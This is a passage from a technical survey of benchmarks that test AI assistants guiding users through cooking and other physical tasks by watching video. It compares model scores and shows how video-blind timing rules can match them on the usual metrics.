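| 7. Pour the rest | 4:00–5:00 | Correct | Confirms at 5:10 | On time |

The user did five steps correctly, and the model confirmed three of them on time without a false alarm, so its completion accuracy is 3/5 = 60%. One of its two alarms was right and it caught one of two mistakes, so its mistake F1 is 0.50. The alarm in step 5 would count even if the model had described the wrong mistake, because the F1 depends only on timing. Few people would want an assistant that makes this many errors, but both numbers are higher than any score below for Qualcomm Interactive Cooking.

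### Errors that carry forward

In the streaming version of the test, the model doesn't get the true start of each step. When it confirms the grinding at 2:15, it starts looking for a filter while the user still has 25 seconds of grinding to do. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore also tested models on each step separately. These are their main-set results from late 2025, with completion accuracy first and mistake F1 second:

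| Model | Whole recipe, streaming | Each step alone |
|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 1.8% / 0.00 | 17.8% / 0.15 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.3% / 0.05 | 19.4% / 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.9% / 0.02 | 38.9% / 0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.1% / 0.02 | Not tested |
| LiveMamba | 31.5% / 0.13 | 51.0% / 0.19 |

LiveMamba is the team's own model, trained on the benchmark's training videos. The others had no training for the task. Among those, Gemini 2.5 Flash confirmed the most completions. (The paper's text gives it 18.9%, which is the table's figure for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.)

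The gap between the columns comes largely from errors that carry forward. A main-set test video has about 14 instructions. A model that handled each one correctly 95% of the time would complete all 14 without an error in only 49% of sessions (0.95¹⁴). But one error doesn't usually make every later step fail. If it did, a model that is right on 51% of single steps would average only about 7% over 14 steps, far below LiveMamba's 31.5%. LiveMamba's training may help here, because it shifted the start of each instruction by up to 30 seconds to teach the model to cope with its own timing errors.

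Several of the untrained models answered "yes" too early, which the researchers attribute to training on questions about complete videos. Another, Qwen2-VL-7B, instead raised so many alarms that it caught 69% of the mistakes, but only 2% of its alarms were right. Many of the mistakes are also hard to see, such as using a tablespoon of sugar instead of a teaspoon. Even LiveMamba caught only a tenth of the mistakes, and only about one in six of its alarms was right.

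### LiveMamba and its re-planner

LiveMamba's language model has only 130 million parameters, so its developers hope it could eventually run on a phone or smart glasses. After each video frame, it outputs either a token that requests the next frame or a token that starts a message, so nobody has to prompt it every five seconds. On a data-centre graphics processor, it handles 8.1 frames a second, about four times as fast as they arrive, and starts a message after 1.1 seconds on average.

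Since recordings of mistakes are scarce, the researchers created examples by changing the instructions paired with correct videos. For example, a video of someone adding two scoops of coffee becomes a mistake if the instruction calls for three. Without these examples, LiveMamba's completion accuracy on the main set fell from 31.5% to 14.3%, and its mistake F1 fell from 0.13 to 0.05.

When the user departs from the plan, a much larger language model, Qwen3-32B, chooses LiveMamba's next instruction. Suppose LiveMamba has told the user to grind the beans, but the user puts the filter in the dripper instead. LiveMamba writes a message describing the difference, which triggers Qwen3-32B to re-plan using the message, the original plan and the completed steps. Qwen3-32B can then repeat the instruction to grind the beans and remove the filter step from the rest of the plan. This takes 6.1 seconds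 on average, which is acceptable while someone is grinding coffee but slow if they are about to pour.

On the Advanced Planning set, the re-planner raised completion accuracy from 10.9% to 12.6% in the streaming test. The set has 238 mistake-free steps, so the difference is about four steps and could easily be chance. The re-planner can't help when LiveMamba doesn't notice that the user has departed from the plan.

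### The same test in 2026

Chen tested newer models on the Advanced Planning set in November 2026, using the per-step version of the test. The video for each instruction begins at the step's true start, but the model has to confirm one step before it gets the next instruction. The scores therefore aren't comparable with LiveMamba's streaming results or with any scores from the main set. In the table, "paired training" refers to Evidence-Contrastive Training, Chen's method of pairing finished and unfinished steps.

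| Model | Training for the task | Completion accuracy | Mistake F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | None | 18.1% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | None | 23.9% | 0.19 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | None | 32.8% | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Paired training | 40.8% | 0.25 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | Paired training | 47.9% | 0.26 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Paired training | 49.6% | 0.17 |

After paired training, two models with about 2 billion parameters each did better on both measures than Qwen3.8-Max, one of the largest models tested. Qwen3.8-Max raised false alarms on 52.9% of the mistake-free steps. Without paired training, InternVL3.5-2B avoided false alarms only because it never raised an alarm.

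The comparison is somewhat unfair to the large models. They received 16 frames at each check, while the small Qwen model received up to 240. For a two-minute stretch of video, 16 frames is one every 7.5 seconds, so a short action could fall between frames. Chen also turned off the large models' reasoning.

The scoring also penalises models that do not accept a badly done step. In these recordings, the cook moves on after a mistake, and a model that keeps waiting for a correct result never gets another instruction. Qwen3.5-397B failed to reach the last step in 24 of the 36 recordings, and in 11 of those, it stopped at a step the cook got wrong. Its completion accuracy would be 28.7% if only the steps it reached were counted. In a real kitchen, it might be right to wait for the user to fix the step.

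Chen's streaming results for the small Qwen model can be compared directly with LiveMamba's. Qwen detected 16–22% of step completions, and LiveMamba detected 12.6%. LiveMamba was slightly better at detecting mistakes, with an F1 of 0.19 compared with Qwen's 0.13–0.18. Small models have improved at noticing that a step is over, but this test shows no sign that they have improved at catching mistakes.

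### Catching a mistake while it happens

In Qualcomm Interactive Cooking, 91% of the mistake alerts in the Advanced Planning test come exactly at the end of a step, when it may be too late to prevent the damage. *Streaming Interventions* (Bhattacharyya, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) introduced Ego-MC-Bench to test whether a model can intervene as soon as a mistake becomes apparent. In Ego-MC-Bench, only 4% of the human coach's corrections came at the end of a step, and the cooks usually fixed the problem after a correction. In the released recordings, 282 of the 298 steps with a mistake end successfully.

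A model that waits for the correct result therefore doesn't usually get stuck, though it can with Qualcomm Interactive Cooking. It also can't rely much on familiar instructions, because only two of the 562 also appear in the Qualcomm training data. The released recordings contain 397 labelled mistakes.

The researchers also created Ego-CoMist, a set of training examples with invented mistakes and corrections, made from ordinary cooking videos. They report that it helps small models most. These are per-step results, two from the benchmark's team and three from Chen:

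| Model | Training for the task | Completion accuracy | Mistake F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 32.7% | 0.18 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | None | 37.9% | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Fine-tuned by the benchmark's team | 33.0% | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Paired training, other cooking videos | 59.0% | 0.25 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | Paired training, other cooking videos | 64.0% | 0.10 |

The team used all 40 sessions and Chen used the 39 released ones, but the difference shouldn't matter much. No model is best at both tasks. InternVL3.5-2B confirmed nearly two-thirds of the mistake-free steps on time but caught at most 7% of the mistakes. Qwen3.8-Max had the highest mistake F1, and about a third of its alarms were right. Together, these figures imply that it also caught about a third of the mistakes.

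Errors carry forward here too. When Gemini 3 Flash had to follow whole recipes, its completion accuracy fell from 32.7% to 10.6%.

### Choosing between a message and silence

The cooking benchmarks above give the model the instruction and test whether it can follow the user's progress. GuideMe also tests whether the model can write the right message, and it covers more than cooking. Its 2,458 videos come from HoloAssist, CaptainCook4D, the cooking collection EgoPER and a fitness collection. A language model wrote the dialogue from the videos' existing action and mistake labels.

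The main test queries a model at every moment when the reference dialogue contains a message, and at a sample of moments when it doesn't. Correct silence earns 100 points, and a false alarm or missed message earns none. When the model speaks at the right moment, it earns 0 to 100 points based on another language model's rating of the message. Liu and colleagues report each outcome as a share of all test moments. The table gives the error rate for each kind of moment, calculated from those shares.

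| Model | Silent when it should speak | Speaks when it should be silent | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 83% | 37.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 70% | 38.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 37% | 56% | 42.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% | 52% | 44.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 67% | 18% | 45.7 |
| Dispider | Nearly 100% | 0% | 43.6 |

Qwen3.5-397B has the highest score, mainly because it speaks less. Dispider, a model designed for live video, scores nearly as well while saying almost nothing. Gemini 3 Pro balances speaking and silence better, but it still speaks at about half of the moments when it should stay silent. When it was queried every second on a smaller set of videos, it produced an unwanted message at 48% of the moments tested, which is too often for a user to work with.

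Models also did worse when the user made a mistake. On the same 100-point scale, Gemini 3 Pro scored 33.0 for giving instructions, 23.1 for corrections and 20.2 for detecting errors. In one video, a user making a mug pizza reached for salsa instead of marinara sauce. Doubao-Seed-1.8, from the Chinese company ByteDance, congratulated the user on finding the pizza sauce and told them to add two tablespoons.

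These scores would probably be lower in live use, because the test normally uses teacher forcing, which means the model is given the correct dialogue history. On a sample of 100 videos, the researchers replaced that history with the model's own earlier messages. Doubao's F1 for matching the reference messages fell from 36.9 to 20.0 out of 100, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 35.7 to 28.0. Once a model has missed a message or given the wrong one, its history no longer shows which step the user is on.

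ProactiveCoachBench adds the level of detail. It tests whether a model can give the next phase, step or action at the right time, using videos from eight collections. *Improving Proactive AI Assistance with Hierarchical Procedural Understanding* reports three measures, each out of 100. One compares the messages with the reference, another scores only the choice between speaking and silence, and a third combines that choice with a language model's rating of the message. These are the results for steps:

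| Model | Match with reference | Speaking or silence | Combined rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.5 | 22.5 | 22.9 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32.5 | 51.2 | 34.5 | 39.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.2 | 59.0 | 41.9 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 38.4 | 9.6 | 20.0 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 50.2 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 59.4 |

A model that always speaks scores close to zero on the measure of when to speak or stay silent, and the untrained Qwen model scores near that. Fine-tuning corrected this but improved the content of the messages much less. Training on phases and actions as well as steps also improved the guidance for steps; the same model averaged 53.1 when trained on steps alone. Knowing that the user has picked up the kettle and started pouring presumably helps the model judge whether the rinse is nearly over.

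The three commercial models tested are all smaller, cheaper versions, so the results are little evidence of how the best available models would perform. The benefit of fine-tuning depends on the data. On EgoProactive, Meta's set of smart-glasses recordings, the fine-tuned Qwen model averaged 49.0, compared with 51.4 for Gemini 3 Flash.

The test is also lenient toward models that announce the next step too early. It takes its silent moments from between 30% and 70% of the way through a phase, step or action, so a model that always announced the next step during the last fifth of the current one would lose no points for it at those moments. The test doesn't score mistake detection separately either.

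### Users who react

The newest models have results on an interactive test. In *Interactive Visual Gym*, from November 2026, the assistant guides a simulated user through tasks in a simulated kitchen or apartment, or in a copy of a phone's settings menu. A language model plays the user and can follow the advice, question it or ignore it, so a bad instruction can ruin the meal, which can't happen with a recording. At set points, the software makes the user forget steps, pick the wrong ingredient or change the plan.

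Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, completing 53.5% of tasks within the time limit, and Gemini 4 Argon was 0.1 points behind. But the phone-settings tasks, which aren't physical, raise both averages a lot. The table shows the kitchen and apartment separately. In each cell, the first number is the share of tasks completed with a short fixed delay before each message, and the second is the share completed with the model's real response time.

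| Model | Cooking | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60.9% / 33.1% | 15.6% / 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.1% / 31.8% | 14.2% / 5.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.9% / 30.0% | 15.6% / 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.2% / 28.4% | 10.7% / 8.0% |
| Muse Glimmer | 40.7% / 42.7% | 12.4% / 9.3% |

Response time changes the ranking. When the test included real delays, Muse Glimmer, a model from Meta with downloadable weights, finished the most cooking tasks, although its messages were much less accurate. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 86% of the cooking errors with the short delay. With its real delay, it identified 64%, and some of its warnings came after the user had already acted.

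The simulated users spoke to the assistant far more often than the 45 human participants they were compared with, which gives the assistant more evidence about their progress than it would get from a quiet cook. But the benchmark's ratings of the assistants' messages agreed with the participants' preferences in 78.5% of comparisons, so the ratings seem to reflect what people want.

The simulated cooks also asked about what they had already done. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 89.5% of questions about how long something had taken, but only 34.8% of those about how many times the user had done something. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest on the counting questions, at 52.8%. Someone who loses count of the scoops of coffee in the filter would do better with an assistant that logs each scoop as it goes in.

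## Do the scores show that a system is watching the user?

In November 2026, Chen scored a timer on Ego-MC-Bench, a cooking benchmark in which a human coach corrects mistakes as they happen. The timer never receives the video. It raises a mistake alarm 25 seconds into every step and confirms the step at 30 seconds. Its mistake F1 was 0.373, while the best published system had reached 0.27, so a ranking by mistake F1 alone would have put the timer first. It got no credit for confirming steps in time, because any alarm during a mistake-free step cancels that credit.

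### Why a timer scores

The invented coffee session from the previous section shows how this can happen. The user made mistakes in step 5 (half the grounds) and step 6 (a ten-second wait). Suppose the labels put each mistake at the end of its step, 20 seconds after the start of step 5 and 30 seconds after the start of step 6. An alarm 25 seconds after the start of each step is within 15 seconds of both labels, so the timer catches both mistakes. It also raises a false alarm in each of the other five steps. Its precision is 2/7 = 0.29, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.44. The model in that session had an F1 of 0.50.

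Elapsed time is almost useless for judging whether a step is complete at a given moment. On Qualcomm Interactive Cooking, given one moment when a step is complete and one when it isn't, elapsed time picks out the complete one about 52% of the time, and guessing would get 50%. But the timer only has to choose when to speak first, and the scoring accepts a wide range of times. The periods in which an answer counts cover 21% of the Qualcomm test videos and 29% of Ego-MC-Bench, where about half of the steps contain a mistake.

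Chen also moved each model's alarms to random moments within the same steps. The trained models' F1 scores changed by at most about 0.03, and a small untrained model's score rose from 0.22 to 0.27. Moving the alarms to different steps lowered the trained models' scores by a third or more. The trained models find steps that contain mistakes, but their F1 scores hardly depend on when in the step they raise the alarm.

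The recordings and their labels also make it easier for the timer to score well. Every recipe in the Qualcomm test also appears in its training videos, so the timer can be set to how long each instruction usually takes. In Ego-MC-Bench, 27 of the 264 mistake-free steps have no labelled end. The scoring software uses their start time instead, so it counts any confirmation in the first 15 seconds of these steps as correct.

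### The video-blind frontier

A rule can also do well on completion accuracy by never raising an alarm. On Ego-MC-Bench, the best such rule confirms 56.1% of mistake-free steps on time but has a mistake F1 of zero. Neither score is informative alone, so Chen compares models with the best combinations of both scores achievable without video.

To find these combinations, Chen ran many policies that use only the elapsed time, the step number, the instruction text and statistics from training recordings. Some use fixed delays. Others confirm a step after a multiple of its usual duration, or raise alarms only for instructions that people often get wrong. A learned policy predicts each step's duration and chance of a mistake from the same information.

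Each policy gives a point on a graph, with completion accuracy on one axis and mistake F1 on the other. The video-blind frontier is the outer edge of these points, with straight lines joining them. For example, one simple rule scores 13.3% and 0.346, and another scores 44.7% and 0.157. Using each on half of the steps should give roughly 29% and 0.25. A model's margin is its mistake F1 minus the best blind F1 at the same or a higher completion accuracy. These are results for Ego-MC-Bench:

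| Model | Completion accuracy | Mistake F1 | Best blind F1 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.7% | 0.18 | 0.33 | −0.15 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, fine-tuned by the benchmark's team | 33.0% | 0.27 | 0.32 | −0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 34.5% | 0.24 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 37.9% | 0.32 | 0.30 | +0.03 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, Evidence-Contrastive Training | 59.0% | 0.25 | 0–0.06 | +0.17 to +0.28 |

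None of the 18 published per-step results on this benchmark lies beyond the frontier. On the Advanced Planning set of Qualcomm Interactive Cooking, all 12 untrained models Chen tested also lie inside the frontier. Evidence-Contrastive Training, which pairs finished and unfinished steps, moves the small Qwen model beyond it, but only by 0.01 to 0.06. When Chen also gave the blind policy the durations of earlier steps, the margin ranged from −0.03 to +0.03. On the main Qualcomm set, LiveMamba is 0.06 beyond the frontier. The winner of a 2026 competition, a combination of two commercial models, is 0.31 beyond it.

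If a model's margin is negative, its score is no evidence that it is watching the user, since a blind policy can do as well. The model may still be using the video, because it might recognise most of what it sees but lose credit through false alarms.

Chen also tuned the blind policies on the test recordings, which favours them. The timer benefits little, since it still scores 0.361 with delays chosen on other videos. The tuning matters more when comparing blind policies with the best published models, because at least two of those models beat all the simple rules and fall inside the frontier only when it includes the learned policy.

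The same problem affects GuideMe, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues. Chen calculated that a system that never speaks would score 43.7, which matches or beats 11 of the 13 published results.

### Recordings that end at the first mistake

An older test of mistake detectors, used for PREGO and the task-graph method, has a more serious flaw. Its recordings of toy assembly and tent-building end at the first mistake. The detector divides each recording into steps, and the test counts the last step as the mistake and the others as correct.

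In the coffee task, such a recording would stop just after the whole beans land in the filter. A program could output two steps at fixed times, label the first correct and the second a mistake, and be right about both. Wen and colleagues tested this rule on both sets of recordings, and it got a perfect average F1 of 1.000, compared with 0.54 and 0.47 for the task-graph method.

Even rules based only on the length and number of steps in correct recordings scored 0.50 and 0.52, compared with PREGO's 0.33 and 0.29. The test also ignores everything after the first mistake, although 73% of the 707 mistakes in the full toy-assembly annotations follow an earlier one. Of the 47 people in the toy-assembly test, 35 also appear in the training videos, so a detector may do worse with people who aren't in those videos.

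Wen and colleagues' replacement uses whole recordings, including those without mistakes. They assign each labelled step the period closer to its end than to any other step's end. An alarm counts as catching a mistake in a step if it comes during that step's period or at the detector's next decision. They set every detector's alarm threshold for the same false-alarm budget, and do the same for the three controls, which are rules that ignore the video.

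The budget makes detectors easier to compare, because any detector can catch more mistakes by raising more alarms. But it doesn't guarantee the same false-alarm rate on new recordings. With a budget of 0.1 false alarms a minute, PROVIA raised 0.075 a minute on the cooking test and 0.126 on the toy-car test.

In the toy-car results, PROVIA ranked mistakes above correct steps better than the three competing detectors did. A comparison without the controls would therefore have put it first, even though it caught fewer mistakes than every control.

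Rules that ignore the video can score poorly on a benchmark. *DriveStreamBench* (2026) tests whether a system watching driving videos alerts the user at the right time. Rules based only on timing scored zero on its main measure, and even a rule given the list of videos that needed an alert scored only 9.9%. A high score on this benchmark is therefore much better evidence that a system uses the video than a high score on a benchmark where such rules do well.

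### Clues in the prompt

Researchers can also replace the video with black frames and count the alarms the system still raises. Chen did this with ProAssist on 57 cooking recordings. The test forced ProAssist to answer every five seconds, although its developers designed it to choose when to speak. ProAssist raised 8,191 alarms with the real video, 38 of them correct, and 9,697 with black frames.

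A model can also get the answer from the wording of the instruction. Bhattacharyya and colleagues use rewritten instructions as training examples of mistakes. These differ in style from the originals, and a model can learn to recognise the style. Chen tested a model trained on this data by deleting the word "Now" from the start of ordinary instructions. The video stayed the same, but the average probability the model assigned to a mistake rose from about 0.02 to 0.75.

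A third clue comes from the time stamps that Qwen3-VL receives between frames. When Chen doubled or halved them, the accuracy of a model trained without paired examples at ranking mistakes above moments with nothing to report fell from 97% to about 80%. The model trained with pairs stayed between 82% and 85%.

When two steps are compared at the same elapsed time, a model can't use that time to tell them apart. In such pairs, the models trained with Evidence-Contrastive Training ranked a mistake above a mistake-free step 75–77% of the time, while ranking by the usual duration of each instruction would give 54%. But the mistake-free step was still in progress, and most of the mistakes came at the end of a step. When Chen compared mistakes with correctly finished steps, accuracy was only 57–64%. These models are much better at recognising that a step is over than at recognising whether the user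 did it correctly.

### What recorded users can't show

In a recording, the user can't follow the assistant's advice. If the assistant warns that the beans are still whole, the user tips them in anyway. The rest of the session then builds on a mistake that a live user might have avoided.

The user's reactions can also help the model. In Ego-MC-Bench, the cook responds to a human coach, so a model could see the cook stop and undo something and still raise an alarm within the 15-second limit. This probably isn't the main explanation for the results of Chen's model, because its correct alarms came a median of one second before the labelled time.

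Teacher forcing helps the model even more by giving it the correct message history. If that history ends with "rinse the filter", the model can read the current step from the message without having tracked anything. *FLUID* uses teacher forcing deliberately to judge individual messages, but the resulting scores can't show whether an assistant keeps its place during a whole task.

Fixed time limits can penalise good timing. A warning given when the user picks up the bag of whole beans, 20 seconds before tipping them in, would count as too early under a 15-second limit, even though it leaves the most time to fix the problem. *FLUID* sets a separate window for each message, based on the evidence available. *DIVE* (2026), a benchmark for live conversation about video, marks the earliest moment at which each mistake becomes visible.

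### Grading what the assistant says

Most guidance benchmarks use another language model to judge the content of messages. In the tests of *EgoVoice*, the judge rated both versions of the system above the untrained model, but couldn't distinguish them from ProAssist or from each other. A timing score separated every pair of systems. The judge's comparisons also left out sessions in which either system stayed silent.

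Liu and colleagues found that when models without streaming training spoke at the right moment, their messages received similar ratings, between 57.5 and 66.6 out of 100. They infer that choosing the moment is the bigger problem. The ratings would also be similar if the judge couldn't distinguish good messages from mediocre ones. However, *FLUID* found that Gemini's score quadrupled when it was told when to speak, which supports Liu and colleagues' interpretation.

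Scoring only the timing avoids the judge but gives credit for wrong explanations. Telling a user that they spilled something won't help if the actual problem is that the beans are whole. Chen checked 25 alarms that the benchmark had counted as correct. Nine named the actual mistake, three named part of it and 13 named a different one. The benchmark credited the model with catching 30% of the mistakes. If the sample is representative, the model caught and at least partly identified about 14%.

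### Why recorded tests are still useful

Recorded tests are cheap, repeatable and safe. Researchers can test every model on the same mistake, including one involving a hot pan, without risking a burn. Andrist and colleagues used recordings to compare five models with several kinds of prompt. Each combination of model and prompt that checked the scene every second needed 32,304 queries, which would be impractical with live users. *FLUID* describes live evaluation as ultimately necessary but "prohibitively expensive and difficult to scale".

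Some of the best checks are possible only with recordings, because they rerun the same session with different time stamps or with video from someone else's kitchen, and a cook can't repeat a session exactly.

But good results on recordings may not carry over to live use. In *User-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs for Activity Assistance* (Verghese, 2025), 18 people wearing recording glasses cooked with help from models. Systems that turned the video into text for a language model did better than models that took in the images directly, both on recordings and with live users. Despite this agreement, the study concludes that scores from recordings don't indicate live performance.

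### A sounder evaluation

The cheapest checks should come first, so that researchers test only promising systems on people.

| Test | What to report |
|---|---|
| Blind rules | The system's margin over the best rule, with the rule tuned on separate recordings |
| Equal-time pairs, swapped videos and black frames | How often it ranks the right step higher, and how its decisions change without the right video |
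| Whole recordings, using the system's own history | Completion accuracy, and mistakes caught at a stated false-alarm rate |
| Timing | The share of steps advanced too early and, separately, the delay for the rest |
| Live users | Task errors, time, workload and trust |

The timer also does worse when tests run whole recordings with the system's own history, because its errors build up from step to step. In Chen's streaming tests on the Advanced Planning set, no blind rule confirmed more than 13.9% of steps on time or had a mistake F1 above 0.135.

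Early and late responses need to be reported separately because they can cancel out in an average. An assistant that is 20 seconds early on half the steps and 20 seconds late on the other half has an average delay of zero. Andrist and colleagues avoid this by reporting premature advances separately from the time saved.

For the live test, one group could make coffee from a printed recipe, another with an assistant that advances only when the user says "next", and a third with an assistant that tracks the steps itself. The researchers would count the mistakes left in the finished coffee, time each session and measure workload with a standard questionnaire such as NASA-TLX. To measure trust, they could include a few harmless wrong instructions and count how many people follow them and how many ignore correct warnings.

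Such a study needs more people than most published studies have. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in failed brews from 40% to 20%, it would need about 80 people in each group. A study with 18 people could still reveal obvious problems, such as instructions that users can't follow.

### A test for "go back"

None of these measures shows whether a correction changes the right part of the task state. A small test could use the five meanings of "go back" described earlier, each at three points in the coffee task. The table shows what the assistant should do. In the third row, the assistant has just advanced by mistake.

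| What the user means | After the rinse, before the grounds | 17 seconds into the wait | Halfway through the final pour |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Show me the last instruction again" | Show 4; keep 1–4 complete | Show 5; keep 1–5 complete and the timer running | Show 6; keep 1–6 complete; don't restart the timer |
| "I never rinsed the filter" | Show 4; keep 1–3 complete | Stay on 6; unmark only 4; say it's too late to rinse | Stay on 7; unmark only 4; say it's too late to rinse |
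| "I didn't say 'next'" | Return from 6 to 5; keep 1–4 complete | Return from 7 to 6; keep 1–5 complete and the timer's original end time | Return from "finished" to 7; keep 1–6 complete |
| "I want to redo it" | If the filter tore, show 3; keep 1 and 2 complete | Make a new plan; check the water and beans | Make a new plan; check the water and beans |
| "Let's make something else" | Save 1–4; show the list of tasks | Save 1–5; show the list; keep the timer running | Save 1–6; show the list |

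Each case should run twice. In one version, the user states the meaning clearly. In the other, the user says only "go back", and a script answers any question from the assistant according to the intended meaning. This gives 30 runs, with three scores for each:

1. **Resulting state.** The viewing position, accepted progress, record of actions and timer must all be right. If the assistant keeps its state only as text, the tester can ask what it thinks the user has done.
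2. **Next utterance.** A person checks it against a short list of what it must and mustn't include. If the grounds are already in the filter, for example, it mustn't tell the user to rinse.
3. **Turns to recover.** This is the number of further things the user has to say before the state is right, up to a limit of four.

The test should continue until the assistant next moves to a new step. After a correction, the assistant may show the right instruction but then skip a step that it still counts as complete.

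This test needs blind controls too. A rule that always shows the previous instruction and changes nothing else gets both the viewing position and accepted progress right in three of the 15 cases. A rule that moves a single step number back by one gets four right. Fifteen cases are also too few to rank similar systems. A system that passes 12 could have a true success rate from about 55% to 93%, so the test should include several voices, wordings and kitchens.

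No published benchmark seems to test spoken corrections during a physical task. Audio MultiChallenge and EchoChain test spoken corrections, but without a physical task. The recorded guidance benchmarks have physical tasks, but their users can't correct the model being tested. Interactive Visual Gym would probably be the easiest to extend, because its simulated users can already question the assistant and change the plan. It would need to add misheard commands and check the task state after each correction.
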